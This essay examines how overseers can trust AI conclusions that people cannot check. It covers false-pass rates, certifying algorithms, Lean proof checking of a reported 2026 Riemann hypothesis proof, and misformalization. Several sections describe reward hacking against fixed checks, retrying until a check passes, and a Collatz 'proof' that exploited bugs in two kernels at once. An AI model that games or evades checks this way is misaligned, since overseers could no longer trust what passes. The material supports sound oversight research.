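# What evidence to demand when an AI's conclusion cannot be checked by humans

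## When a conclusion goes beyond what people can check

AI oversight means deciding whether to rely on what an AI system produces. The overseer might be a hospital considering an AI's diagnosis, a journal reviewing an AI-written proof, or a regulator deciding whether a new model can be sold. The oldest method of oversight is to have someone competent follow the argument, rerun the code or look up the source, then accept or reject the claim based on what they find. But AI systems now reach some conclusions in ways that no person can fully follow, so overseers need another kind of evidence for those conclusions.

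### How a claim gets out of reach

An argument can be too long for anyone to check. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that he released the proof as about 17 million lines of code with no readable paper. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) puts the written version at about 60,000 pages. Specialists could probably follow any given page, but reading them all at ten pages a day would take more than sixteen years.

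A short argument can also be impossible to check if one of its steps rests on a judgment that nobody can reconstruct. Suppose an AI system looks at a photograph of a retina and reports early disease, but an eye doctor who studies the same photograph sees nothing. The argument is only one line long, yet the doctor cannot check how the system reached its conclusion. Human experts pose a milder version of the problem because at least their colleagues share their tradecraft, whereas an AI system may rely on tradecraft that no person shares. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a set of graduate-level science questions that generally depend on difficult concepts and on tradecraft that experts do not write down. Another specialist in the same subfield can answer them, but a scientist from another field struggles even with a search engine and tens of minutes per question.

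Other claims are about outcomes that nobody can observe in time. If an AI system advises that a nuclear waste store will not leak for 10,000 years, engineers may read the whole report in a week and agree with every line, but they cannot wait to see whether the store leaks. Much shorter delays cause the same problem. A regulator must decide this year whether to license a drug whose effect on cancer rates may take thirty years to appear.

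### Finding and checking

Overseers have reason for hope because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but to check a filled-in grid, a reader only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once, and that the printed clues are unchanged.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. *The P vs NP problem*, an introduction for general readers, explains that every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are the same is an open question. A fast method for solving every problem in NP would close much of the gap between finding solutions and checking them. Rumors of such a method circulated in the autumn of 2026, but America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found no published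 result behind them.

Factoring large numbers is a cleaner example than sudoku. The RSA numbers are a set of challenges, each the product of two secret primes. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number online and said that it divides RSA-260, which no one had publicly factored. According to Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Lu gave almost no account of his method beyond a dubious remark about pencil and paper, but anybody could check his claim by doing the division. Later that month Weis published both factors of a 270-digit number in *RSA-896* (2026), having found them with Claude's help. Eisele reported in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) that the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). An ordinary laptop can confirm in a fraction of a second that the factors multiply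 to give the original number.

Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) covers speculation that an AI company has a much faster method, though no company has published one. If the rumor were true, finding factors would take less computation, and people could still check them as easily as they do now.

Other questions don't have this advantage. A filled-in grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but not that it has only one. A programmer can usually confirm a security hole once somebody points to it, but confirming that a program has no holes means ruling out every possible attack. Checking something can also be harder than producing it. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

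A good reply to Turing's example is that an overseer does not have to judge arbitrary programs. They can ask for a program together with a proof that it stops, and reject any program that comes without one. This puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. It works only if such a proof exists, the AI has the resources to produce it, and the overseer has a reliable way to check it.

### Four questions for any check

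A protocol is an agreed procedure for handing over evidence and checking it. Four questions bring out most of what matters about one:

- What does the AI hand over?
- Who or what checks it?
- What must the overseer still trust?
- How could a false claim pass?

For RSA-896, the AI's user provides two numbers, and any program that can multiply can check them. The overseer still has to trust that program, the machine it runs on, and their copy of the original challenge number. Together these form the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a passed check to mean what it seems to mean. A false pair of factors could pass only if something in the trusted base is broken. The check covers only the factors, not how they were found, so Lu's digits would still divide RSA-260 even if he had made up his account of using pencil and paper.

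A check is sound if it rejects false claims, always or with high probability. It is complete if it accepts true claims that come with honest support. A useful check needs both properties, because a check that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. Checking a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors is perfectly sound and complete. Most checks on AI claims are not, so the figure to ask about is the false-pass rate, the chance that a false claim passes.

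Checks that look for mistakes need particular care here. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using AI models to produce and attack results in economic theory, warns that a verifier that fails to break a claim has shown only that the attacks it tried did not work. If the proposing model and the attacking model both accepted a flawed lemma, the flaw would go unnoticed. Such shared mistakes, called correlated errors, make agreement between checkers weaker evidence than it seems.

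### What a pass is worth

Suppose an overseer knows three numbers: the prior p, meaning the chance that a claim is true before any check; the chance c that a true claim passes; and the false-pass rate f. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the chance that a claim is true once it has passed:

P(true | pass) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

If an overseer checks 1,000 claims with a prior of 10%, 100 are true and 900 are false. If true claims pass 90% of the time and the false-pass rate is 5%, 90 true claims and 45 false ones pass. Only 67% of the 135 accepted claims are true, so the overseer is wrong about one in three of them, even though the check rejects 95% of false claims. With a false-pass rate of 0.1%, fewer than one of the 900 false claims passes on average, and the posterior is 99%.

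The prior probability that a claim is true deserves as much attention as the check. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a system that generates candidate discoveries, filters them through an imperfect verifier and retrains on those that pass. As the easy discoveries run out, true candidates become rarer, and a fixed false-pass rate eventually lets in false ones faster than true ones. The paper calls this the contamination trap. In the example above, a claim that passes the check with a 0.1% false-pass rate is 99% likely to be true if one claim in ten is true, but only 47% likely if one in a thousand is. Overseers most want help with surprising claims, which tend to have low priors.

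Length also raises the false-pass rate, because people check long documents by sampling. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives the example of a document with 40 statements, two of them false. A reader who checks five at random misses both errors about 76% of the time. If a document has a 50% chance of containing two false statements, a reader who finds no errors must have checked 5 statements out of 10, or 40 out of 80, to be 80% confident that it doesn't contain them. Adding true statements therefore makes a bad document more likely to pass. Sampling is riskier for a proof than for a summary, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof.

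### A system that keeps trying

So far each claim has had one attempt. If the system instead writes 100 independent wrong arguments for every false claim and submits any that passes, with a false-pass rate of 0.1% per argument, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Without any change to the check, about 86 of the 900 false claims now pass, along with the 90 true ones. The probability that a passing claim is true falls to about 51%.

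| False-pass rate per argument | Wrong arguments tried | False-pass rate per claim | Chance that a passed claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 51% |
| 5% | 100 | 99.4% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.1% | 99% |

These figures assume a 10% prior and a 90% pass rate for true claims, and that both rates hold for the claim at hand as well as on average. They also assume that the system makes a single honest argument for each true claim. If it can retry true claims too, nearly all of them pass and the 51% becomes 54%. The overseer sees only the argument that passed and does not know about the 99 that failed. As long as each argument has a 0.1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is at most 10%, even if the arguments are not independent.

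Experiments show the same drift. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) grouped math problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier passed one of its answers. Human graders judged 28% of the passed answers false on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. The extra attempts explain only part of this increase. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that a model solves the easy tasks early, so the remaining tasks are hard ones on which a passing answer is more likely to be wrong. In Bayes' rule, this corresponds to a lower prior probability that an answer is correct.

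Training against the check is worse than retrying, because the model no longer produces wrong arguments that pass only by chance. Developers often reward a model in training for passing a check, and the model can learn whatever earns the pass. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to score well without doing what the check was meant to reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training against a fixed pass/fail check favors hacked responses over correct ones that earn the same reward.

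In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained it on those judgments. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%, and its false-pass rate on wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%. By Bayes' rule, a pass before training raised the chance that an answer was correct from about 21% to 28%; after training, a pass changed that chance by only about one point. A panel of three models from different families still passed 55% of the wrong answers, even though a pass required all three to agree. The setup exaggerates the effect somewhat, because Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was much smaller where the model was already right most of the time.

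The judge's false-pass rate on wrong answers fell from 72% to about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. But this requires a judge who can solve the problem unaided, and the overseer has no such judge for claims beyond human reach. Asking the same judge repeatedly is not a substitute. A wrong answer with a 60% chance of fooling a judge on a single call has a 73% chance of fooling it on a majority of nine calls, according to the formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026).

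An overseer should therefore ask how hard a system has searched for a pass, and tighten the standard to match. To get back to 99% after 100 blind attempts, the false-pass rate per argument has to fall from 0.1% to 0.001%. Testing alone will rarely establish a rate that low. By a standard rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 false claims with no false passes, and showing that it is below 0.001% takes 300,000. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also cautions that its own measured rate of zero holds for the cases tested and not for every possible answer, and training can lead a model to the untested answers that pass falsely. This is a strong reason to prefer checks like multiplication, whose soundness follows from how they work, and otherwise to keep back a check that the system has never trained against.

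### A matter of cost, or a limit

Researchers who work on oversight disagree about which difficulty is central. Some think it is mainly a shortage of human time. An AI system may carry out thousands of tasks a day, and a person with enough time could judge any one of them, but no one has time to judge them all. On this view, a good method of oversight gives more reliable verdicts for the same hours of human work. Prices lend this view some support. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written misinformation, found that an article cost 1.4 cents to generate with one of Anthropic's models and 17.9 cents to fact-check with an AI agent, about 13 times as much. For the cheapest models the ratio passed 100. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, sees the same imbalance in research papers and blames part of it on prose. Authors know which evidence supports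 which claim, but their papers leave much of that implicit, so every reader has to work it out again. Ma proposes that authors record this structure once, so that others can check it piece by piece.

The opposing view is that people cannot check some claims, no matter how much effort they put in. In slides on AI systems that debate before a human judge, Bowman leaves open whether the simplest argument for some answers is too complex for any judge, and whether human judges have blind spots that training cannot remove. If either is true, more hours of checking would not help.

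In practice the two views often lead to the same advice, because a check that costs more than a project's whole budget is out of reach whether or not it is possible in principle. They differ on where to put the effort. Overlong arguments seem to be mostly a cost problem, and cheaper checking, including methods that split a judgment into smaller ones, can help a lot. The doctor facing the retinal photograph may gain nothing from another year of study if people cannot learn to see the pattern. For an outcome decades away, money can buy better models and more early indicators, but the overseer still has to decide before the outcome occurs.

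## Proof certificates and the programs that check them

The check on RSA-896 works well because it doesn't depend on how the factors were found. Many other problems allow the same kind of check. A program can produce its answer together with a proof certificate, a record that lets a much simpler program confirm the answer without repeating the search. Computer scientists call a program that produces such certificates a certifying algorithm.

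Suppose a host wants to seat wedding guests at two tables so that no two feuding guests sit together. The host gives a program the list of feuds, and the program reports whether a seating plan exists. In graph theory, each guest is a vertex and each feud is an edge between two vertices. The question is whether the graph is bipartite, meaning that every vertex can be colored red or blue so that each edge joins a red vertex to a blue one.

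If the answer is yes, the coloring is the certificate. The checker goes down the list of feuds and confirms that each pair sits at different tables. If the answer is no, the program can give an odd cycle, a ring of an odd number of guests in which each one has a feud with the next, so the checker doesn't have to try all 2^100 ways to seat 100 guests at two tables. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all have feuds with one another. If Ana sits at the red table, Ben must sit at the blue one, and his feud with Chloe then forces her to the red table with Ana. The same happens in any odd ring, because the tables have to alternate around it and an odd number of guests cannot alternate all the way round.

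The program can always find either a seating plan or an odd ring. It seats one guest at the red table, all that guest's enemies at the blue table, their enemies at the red table, and so on. It then repeats this with any guests it has not reached. If no two enemies share a table, it has a seating plan. If two do, the program traces each of them back along the chain of feuds that put them there until the chains meet. Because both guests are at the same table, their chains are both even or both odd in length, so together they contain an even number of feuds. The feud between the two guests closes the ring and makes the total odd.

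A valid ring rules out every seating plan, even if the program that found it is full of bugs or an AI system produced it to mislead the host. The host has to trust only the checker, their own copy of the feud list, and the short argument that an odd ring makes the seating impossible. A failed check shows only that the certificate is bad, and the answer may still be right. A valid certificate covers one guest list, so it gives the host no reason to trust the program's next answer unchecked.

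Most mathematical theorems have no certificate as compact as a seating plan, but a proof that spells out every logical step is also a certificate.

### From Lean code to a checked proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematics that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013, and its users have since built a shared library called Mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib now holds nearly 300,000 theorems.

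An author writes a statement in Lean and then a proof, usually using tactics, which are commands that make Lean carry out steps such as simplifying an equation or working through a list of cases. Lean runs the tactics and assembles a proof term, the complete record of the argument. Lean treats each statement as a type of object and each proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and swaps its halves.

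Lean's kernel checks that proof by confirming that the function turns any object of the first type into an object of the second. The kernel is a small program that does this for every step of every proof. Tactics can be buggy, and an AI system can write a proof by a route nobody understands, but the kernel should still reject a bad proof term.

A proof can also rest on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Of Lean's three standard axioms, the first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second allows a proof to pick an object from any collection that is not empty, and the third concerns grouping objects that count as equivalent. Authors can add their own axioms, and an author who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could then prove it in a single line. The placeholder "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, has much the same effect. Lean can list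 everything a theorem assumes, so a reader who checks the list will see any added axiom or use of "sorry". An author may have an honest reason to add an axiom, such as needing an earlier result that is too hard to put into Lean, but in a discussion among Lean users Rute (2025) warned that each added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

Authors normally look for the blue double check marks that Lean's editor shows beside a proved theorem. Lean's reference manual recommends these marks for honest authors, who may make mistakes but are trying to write a valid proof. It puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in a different category, along with code written to mislead. The problem is that Lean code can run programs while it is being compiled, and those programs can interfere with much more than the proof term.

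In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated a flaw in Lean. A screenshot in its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows blue check marks beside a few nonsensical lines that supposedly prove one of the hardest theorems in number theory. The flaw was in one of Lean's basic functions for cutting up text, not in the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next version.

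Overseers can avoid much of this risk by exporting the proof. An export program writes the proof term to a file that contains only data, and a kernel on another computer can then check the proof without running any of the author's code. That kernel can be Lean's own or another that programmers have written from scratch, such as nanoda, written in Rust, or lean4lean, written in Lean itself.

A valid proof may prove the wrong theorem. If the claimant's files redefine "prime number", a theorem about primes could become trivial without a word of its statement changing. A tool called Comparator checks for this. The overseer writes a challenge file containing the statements to be proved, with "sorry" in place of each proof, and the claimant supplies a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the code can reach. It then confirms that the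 solution proves the same statements as the challenge and uses only axioms on the overseer's list, and that the kernel accepts it. According to Lean's documentation, the result can be trusted only if the sandbox holds, the user doesn't run the tool with administrator rights, and the kernel is correct. If the user also turns on nanoda, a second kernel, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

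Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, turned these precautions into four questions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. The questions are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, whether the proof relies on a bug in the kernel, and whether the formal statement means what people intend. A kernel cannot check the last of these. Buzzard posted the questions on November 12, eight days before the Riemann proof appeared. At the time, their obvious use was to check the several hundred AI-written papers OpenAI had released the month before.

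### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge's release contained 175,187 files. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in them. The five theorems that mattered were the Riemann hypothesis, in Mathlib's existing wording, and four that extended it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of Riemann's function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

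Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had most of the checks done the same day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the times at which they finished:

| Time on November 20 (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Replay every file through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
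| 19:05 | Replay the exported proof through nanoda | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| 21:19 | Replay the exported proof through con-leche, a third kernel | Accepted after just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| 21:19 | Compare the five statements with the challenge, using con-leche | All five match |
| About 21:55 | Replay every file through lean4lean | All accepted, five of them on a second run |

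Sutherland also confirmed that the five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms and that the copy of Mathlib they use matched the official one byte for byte. The second check rules out a proof that is valid only with a doctored library.

The five rerun files needed more computing steps than lean4lean allows by default, and they passed once Sutherland raised the limit. Older copies of con-leche and another checker, con-ron, stopped without a verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. These were failures of completeness, which delay checking but don't cause a checker to accept anything false.

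Torres notes that Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the code after Sutherland did. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran four checks on the university's servers: a full compilation, a list of axioms, a replay through Lean's kernel, and another through nanoda. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all four had passed by November 21.

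That day the people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, declared their "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered each of Buzzard's four questions in the proof's favor. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis.

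Some runs were still going on the morning of November 22. Maier lists Lean's default kernel and its stricter "paranoid" kernel, neither of which had finished checking the exported proof, and the kernel stages of the official Comparator run. Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator. Lean's own kernels use one thread at a time, so a 62-gigabyte file takes them many hours, and the delay was no sign of trouble. But the unfinished kernel runs seem to conflict with the joint statement, which names Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. The statement may refer to the file-by-file replay, which that kernel had certainly completed.

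Little was missing at that point. Four other kernels had accepted the export, and con-leche had already matched the statements. There was also indirect evidence from Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors that mathematicians had long known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers joined Alpöge's proof to an existing Lean proof of that equivalence, and the combined result passed a full Comparator run. Comparator checks everything a theorem depends on, so that run must have covered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as well.

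The full set of checks then succeeded on a different version of the proof. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein checked it with Comparator's paranoid mode, which runs six kernels: Lean's default and paranoid kernels, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. All six had accepted it after five hours. Rubinstein ran the checks without the sandbox because his university's cluster doesn't allow it, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. A theorem needs only one valid proof, so the case for the Riemann hypothesis no longer depends on the outcome of the slow runs on the original 17 million lines.

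Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so the model that helped find the proof also helped run the tests on it. This would be a serious weakness if the only evidence were a summary from Claude Code that everything had passed. But Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs, a digital fingerprint of each file and the commands for repeating the checks, so anyone can run a kernel on the export without using Claude. They don't need to know whether the export came from Alpöge's code, because any file that passes against the challenge is a proof of the challenge.

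### When the kernel is wrong

Four months earlier, Lean had accepted a purported proof of the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle for nearly a century. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

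On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof, produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean and nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", Lean's statement of a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a kernel that accepts a proof of "False" can be made to accept any theorem. According to de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the fix came one hour after Gopinathan's report.

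The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. These define a kind of object that can contain a collection of objects of the same kind, as a computer folder can contain a list of folders. In some cases the kernel skipped part of the type check. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for the repaired version, the bug could defeat Comparator too, because Comparator relied on the same kernel.

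Nanoda, which existed to catch such problems, did not have this bug but had another, which someone had reported independently and its developer had only just fixed. Kumar's file exploited both bugs.

This shows the limit of counting how many kernels accept a proof. Suppose that two kernels each wrongly accept one in a million proofs that contain an honest mistake, and that their bugs are unrelated. Both would accept about one in a trillion such proofs. But someone who knows of a bug in each kernel can write a single proof that triggers both, and so could an AI system that has learned to pass checks by any means. The one-in-a-trillion estimate doesn't apply to proofs written this way.

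So far this danger seems to be mostly hypothetical. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and wrote con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. He did see a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs that people found with AI help in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. A few days before the Collatz affair, Patrick Hulin had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find another, milder soundness bug in Lean's kernel. According to Lean's notes on the earlier fix (2026), exploiting that bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator was not affected.

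The spike can be read pessimistically or optimistically. The kernel had carried these bugs through years of use, and nobody knows how many remain. But AI systems now find bugs faster than before, and each repair is permanent and protects everyone. For an overseer, it matters when a proof was checked. A proof that passed in June 2026 is worth rerunning through the repaired kernels, and the exported file makes that easy.

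### Better checkers

The first response was to add more kernels. Lean's developers host a public collection, the Lean Kernel Arena, which had 36 checkers by early December, according to Breitner. The reason for having several, according to slides from Lean (2026), is that when one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug that might otherwise have stayed hidden. More kernels also make an attack harder, because the attacker's proof has to get past all of them. But the 36 checkers provide less protection than 36 fully independent ones would, because programmers who read the same description of Lean's logic may misunderstand the same passage, and some checkers include code from others.

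More kernels would not help if the logic itself were flawed, because a kernel that followed every rule correctly would still accept a false theorem. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that offers some reassurance. Werner showed how to translate a close relative of Lean's logic into set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. If set theory with those assumptions is free of contradictions, so is the translated logic.

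A kernel could certify its own work in the same way. Breitner began his first attempt at this with Claude at the end of July. It was a version of nanoda that translated each of its steps into set theory and proved there that the step was correct. This would have been a certifying algorithm for checking proofs. It would have supplied a certificate for each proof it accepted, so nobody would have had to trust the kernel in general. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical, and Breitner gave it up.

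His later checker, con-leche, requires that work only once. It comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, whatever file someone gives it. The proof covers both programming mistakes and flaws in Lean's logic, which is why the joint statement on the Riemann proof singled out con-leche and con-ron. It would also rule out a repeat of the Collatz affair, at least for anyone who uses either checker.

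Even a verified checker has a trusted base. For con-leche, this consists of the program that checks the proof about con-leche, the compiler that translates it into processor instructions, and the assumption that set theory is consistent. None of these seems likely to let a false theorem through. The proof about con-leche is also fixed, so a claimant cannot alter it to suit the theorem they want to pass and would have to find a mistake that is already there.

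Another approach is to make the kernel simpler. After the Collatz affair, the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* argued that Lean's kernel does too much, though it conceded that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs. The complaint is reasonable, because each feature in the kernel is another place for a mistake that no later step will catch. Lean's developers seem to agree at least in part, and have begun a "Kernel Logic Renovation" to simplify the logic and make checkers for it easier to write.

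A kernel cannot protect the machine that compiles the author's code, so the code must also be compiled in isolation. For the Riemann proof, volunteers compiled the whole archive a second time in a sandbox with no access to the network or the rest of the machine. Maier reports that this produced the same exported file as before. If hidden code had tampered with the first build from outside the proof, the two files would probably have differed.

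### The price of a check

A certificate is useful only to someone with enough computing power to check it. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, is 13 million lines of Lean, which Claude wrote in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so its truth was not in doubt. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, he tried to compile it in a sandbox on his own machine and soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, so it gave him temporary use of a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He recounts on Xena that this was enough to compile the code.

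Few overseers have a machine like that, and if they borrow one from the claimant, it becomes part of the trusted base. Nothing suggests that borrowing caused a problem here. But a regulator checking a company's proof that its product is safe would want to run the check on the regulator's own computer, or at least on one rented from somebody other than the company.

The effort can also be out of proportion to the result. In November 2026 another project used Lean to confirm the Riemann hypothesis up to a height of 10^8, which means checking only the part of Riemann's function below that point, where nobody doubted the answer. According to figures from the project quoted in a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), this took 240 million lines of code, including blank lines and documentation, and more than 240,000 processor-hours on a supercomputer, or 27 years on a single processor core. The certificate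 was far longer than the later proof of the entire hypothesis.

Once someone has compiled a proof and exported it, checking it is much faster. The original Riemann proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, according to a Chinese news report by Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Sutherland's instructions let other people skip this slow and risky step, in which the author's code runs. They can instead download the exported proof and run con-leche on it, which takes under four minutes with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory.

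Shortening the proof helps too. Volunteers removed about a fifth of the original code within days, and Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, tracked the line count as it fell to 13.7 million. Sernau's rewrite shortened the proof far more. Jay reports that an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build the compact version in one to two hours if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib. Only 6.6% of the original belonged to the final argument, and the rest built up the mathematics that the argument needed.

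The claimant is usually in the best position to do this shortening, since it has the model that wrote the proof and the computers to run it. An overseer can therefore reasonably set a limit on the time and memory needed to check the certificate, and leave it to the claimant to meet that limit.

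## Whether the certified statement is the claim that matters

When a kernel accepts a proof, it confirms the formal statement, the claim as somebody wrote it in the checker's language. The overseer usually cares about a sentence in English, perhaps from a paper's abstract or a press release. Lean users call a mismatch between the two a misformalization. In the discussion that opened with Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Boris Alexeev called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

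### How a statement goes wrong

On Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line Lean example that defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This claim is false, though most readers would take it for the theorem that Wiles proved. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still compiles the definition because the statement is well formed.

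A sound kernel would never accept a proof of this version, so someone trying to prove it would probably notice the mistake. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the extreme value theorem. According to this theorem, a continuous function on a closed, bounded and nonempty set of real numbers has a highest point, meaning some x where the function is at least as high as at every y. If the formal statement reverses the order of "some x" and "every y", it means only that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. A kernel would accept the one-line proof, and a hurried reader might think it had confirmed the real theorem.

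Lean's conventions cause other errors. Lean gives a value to some operations that mathematicians leave undefined. For example, dividing by zero gives zero. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) describes a textbook statement that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook assumes that the matrices have inverses. An AI system translated the statement into Lean word for word, but Lean assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of a matrix that has none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false.

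Zhang and colleagues measured how often such errors occur by having AI systems translate 227 university-level statements. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced Lean code that compiled for 87% of them, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 24% of the 227 compiled with the wrong meaning. Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled about 95% of the statements. A judge rejected 54 of their translations, but other AI runs reviewed those 54 more closely and found real errors in only four. They did not review the translations the judge had accepted, and both models may have seen the source textbooks in training. Research mathematics is also harder to translate, because a statement may depend on definitions from many earlier papers.

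### What OpenAI's Lean code covered

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of its October 2026 release, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs". Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Buzzard's later post on Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Buzzard had the impression that the company had published while some formalizations were still incomplete.

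One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an inequality between two numbers attached to algebraic structures called local rings. Mathematicians had been trying to settle it since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. Even if that file passed every kernel in the Lean Kernel Arena, an overseer would still have no formal evidence for Lech's conjecture.

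A certificate can also match a paper's theorem without matching its argument. OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found differences between the written proof and the Lean version. For example, one lemma in the written proof controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less.

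Bastounis and colleagues show in a small experiment how this can happen. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked it to put the argument into Lean. It silently fixed the mistake and returned a correct proof. They do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. An overseer who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean code, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the written proof has to check that lemma separately.

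### The definitions behind a statement

A formal statement of a few lines can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. If one of those definitions is wrong, the statement means something different even though its wording is the same. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the list of axioms won't reveal the error, because the error changes what the theorem claims, not how the proof works.

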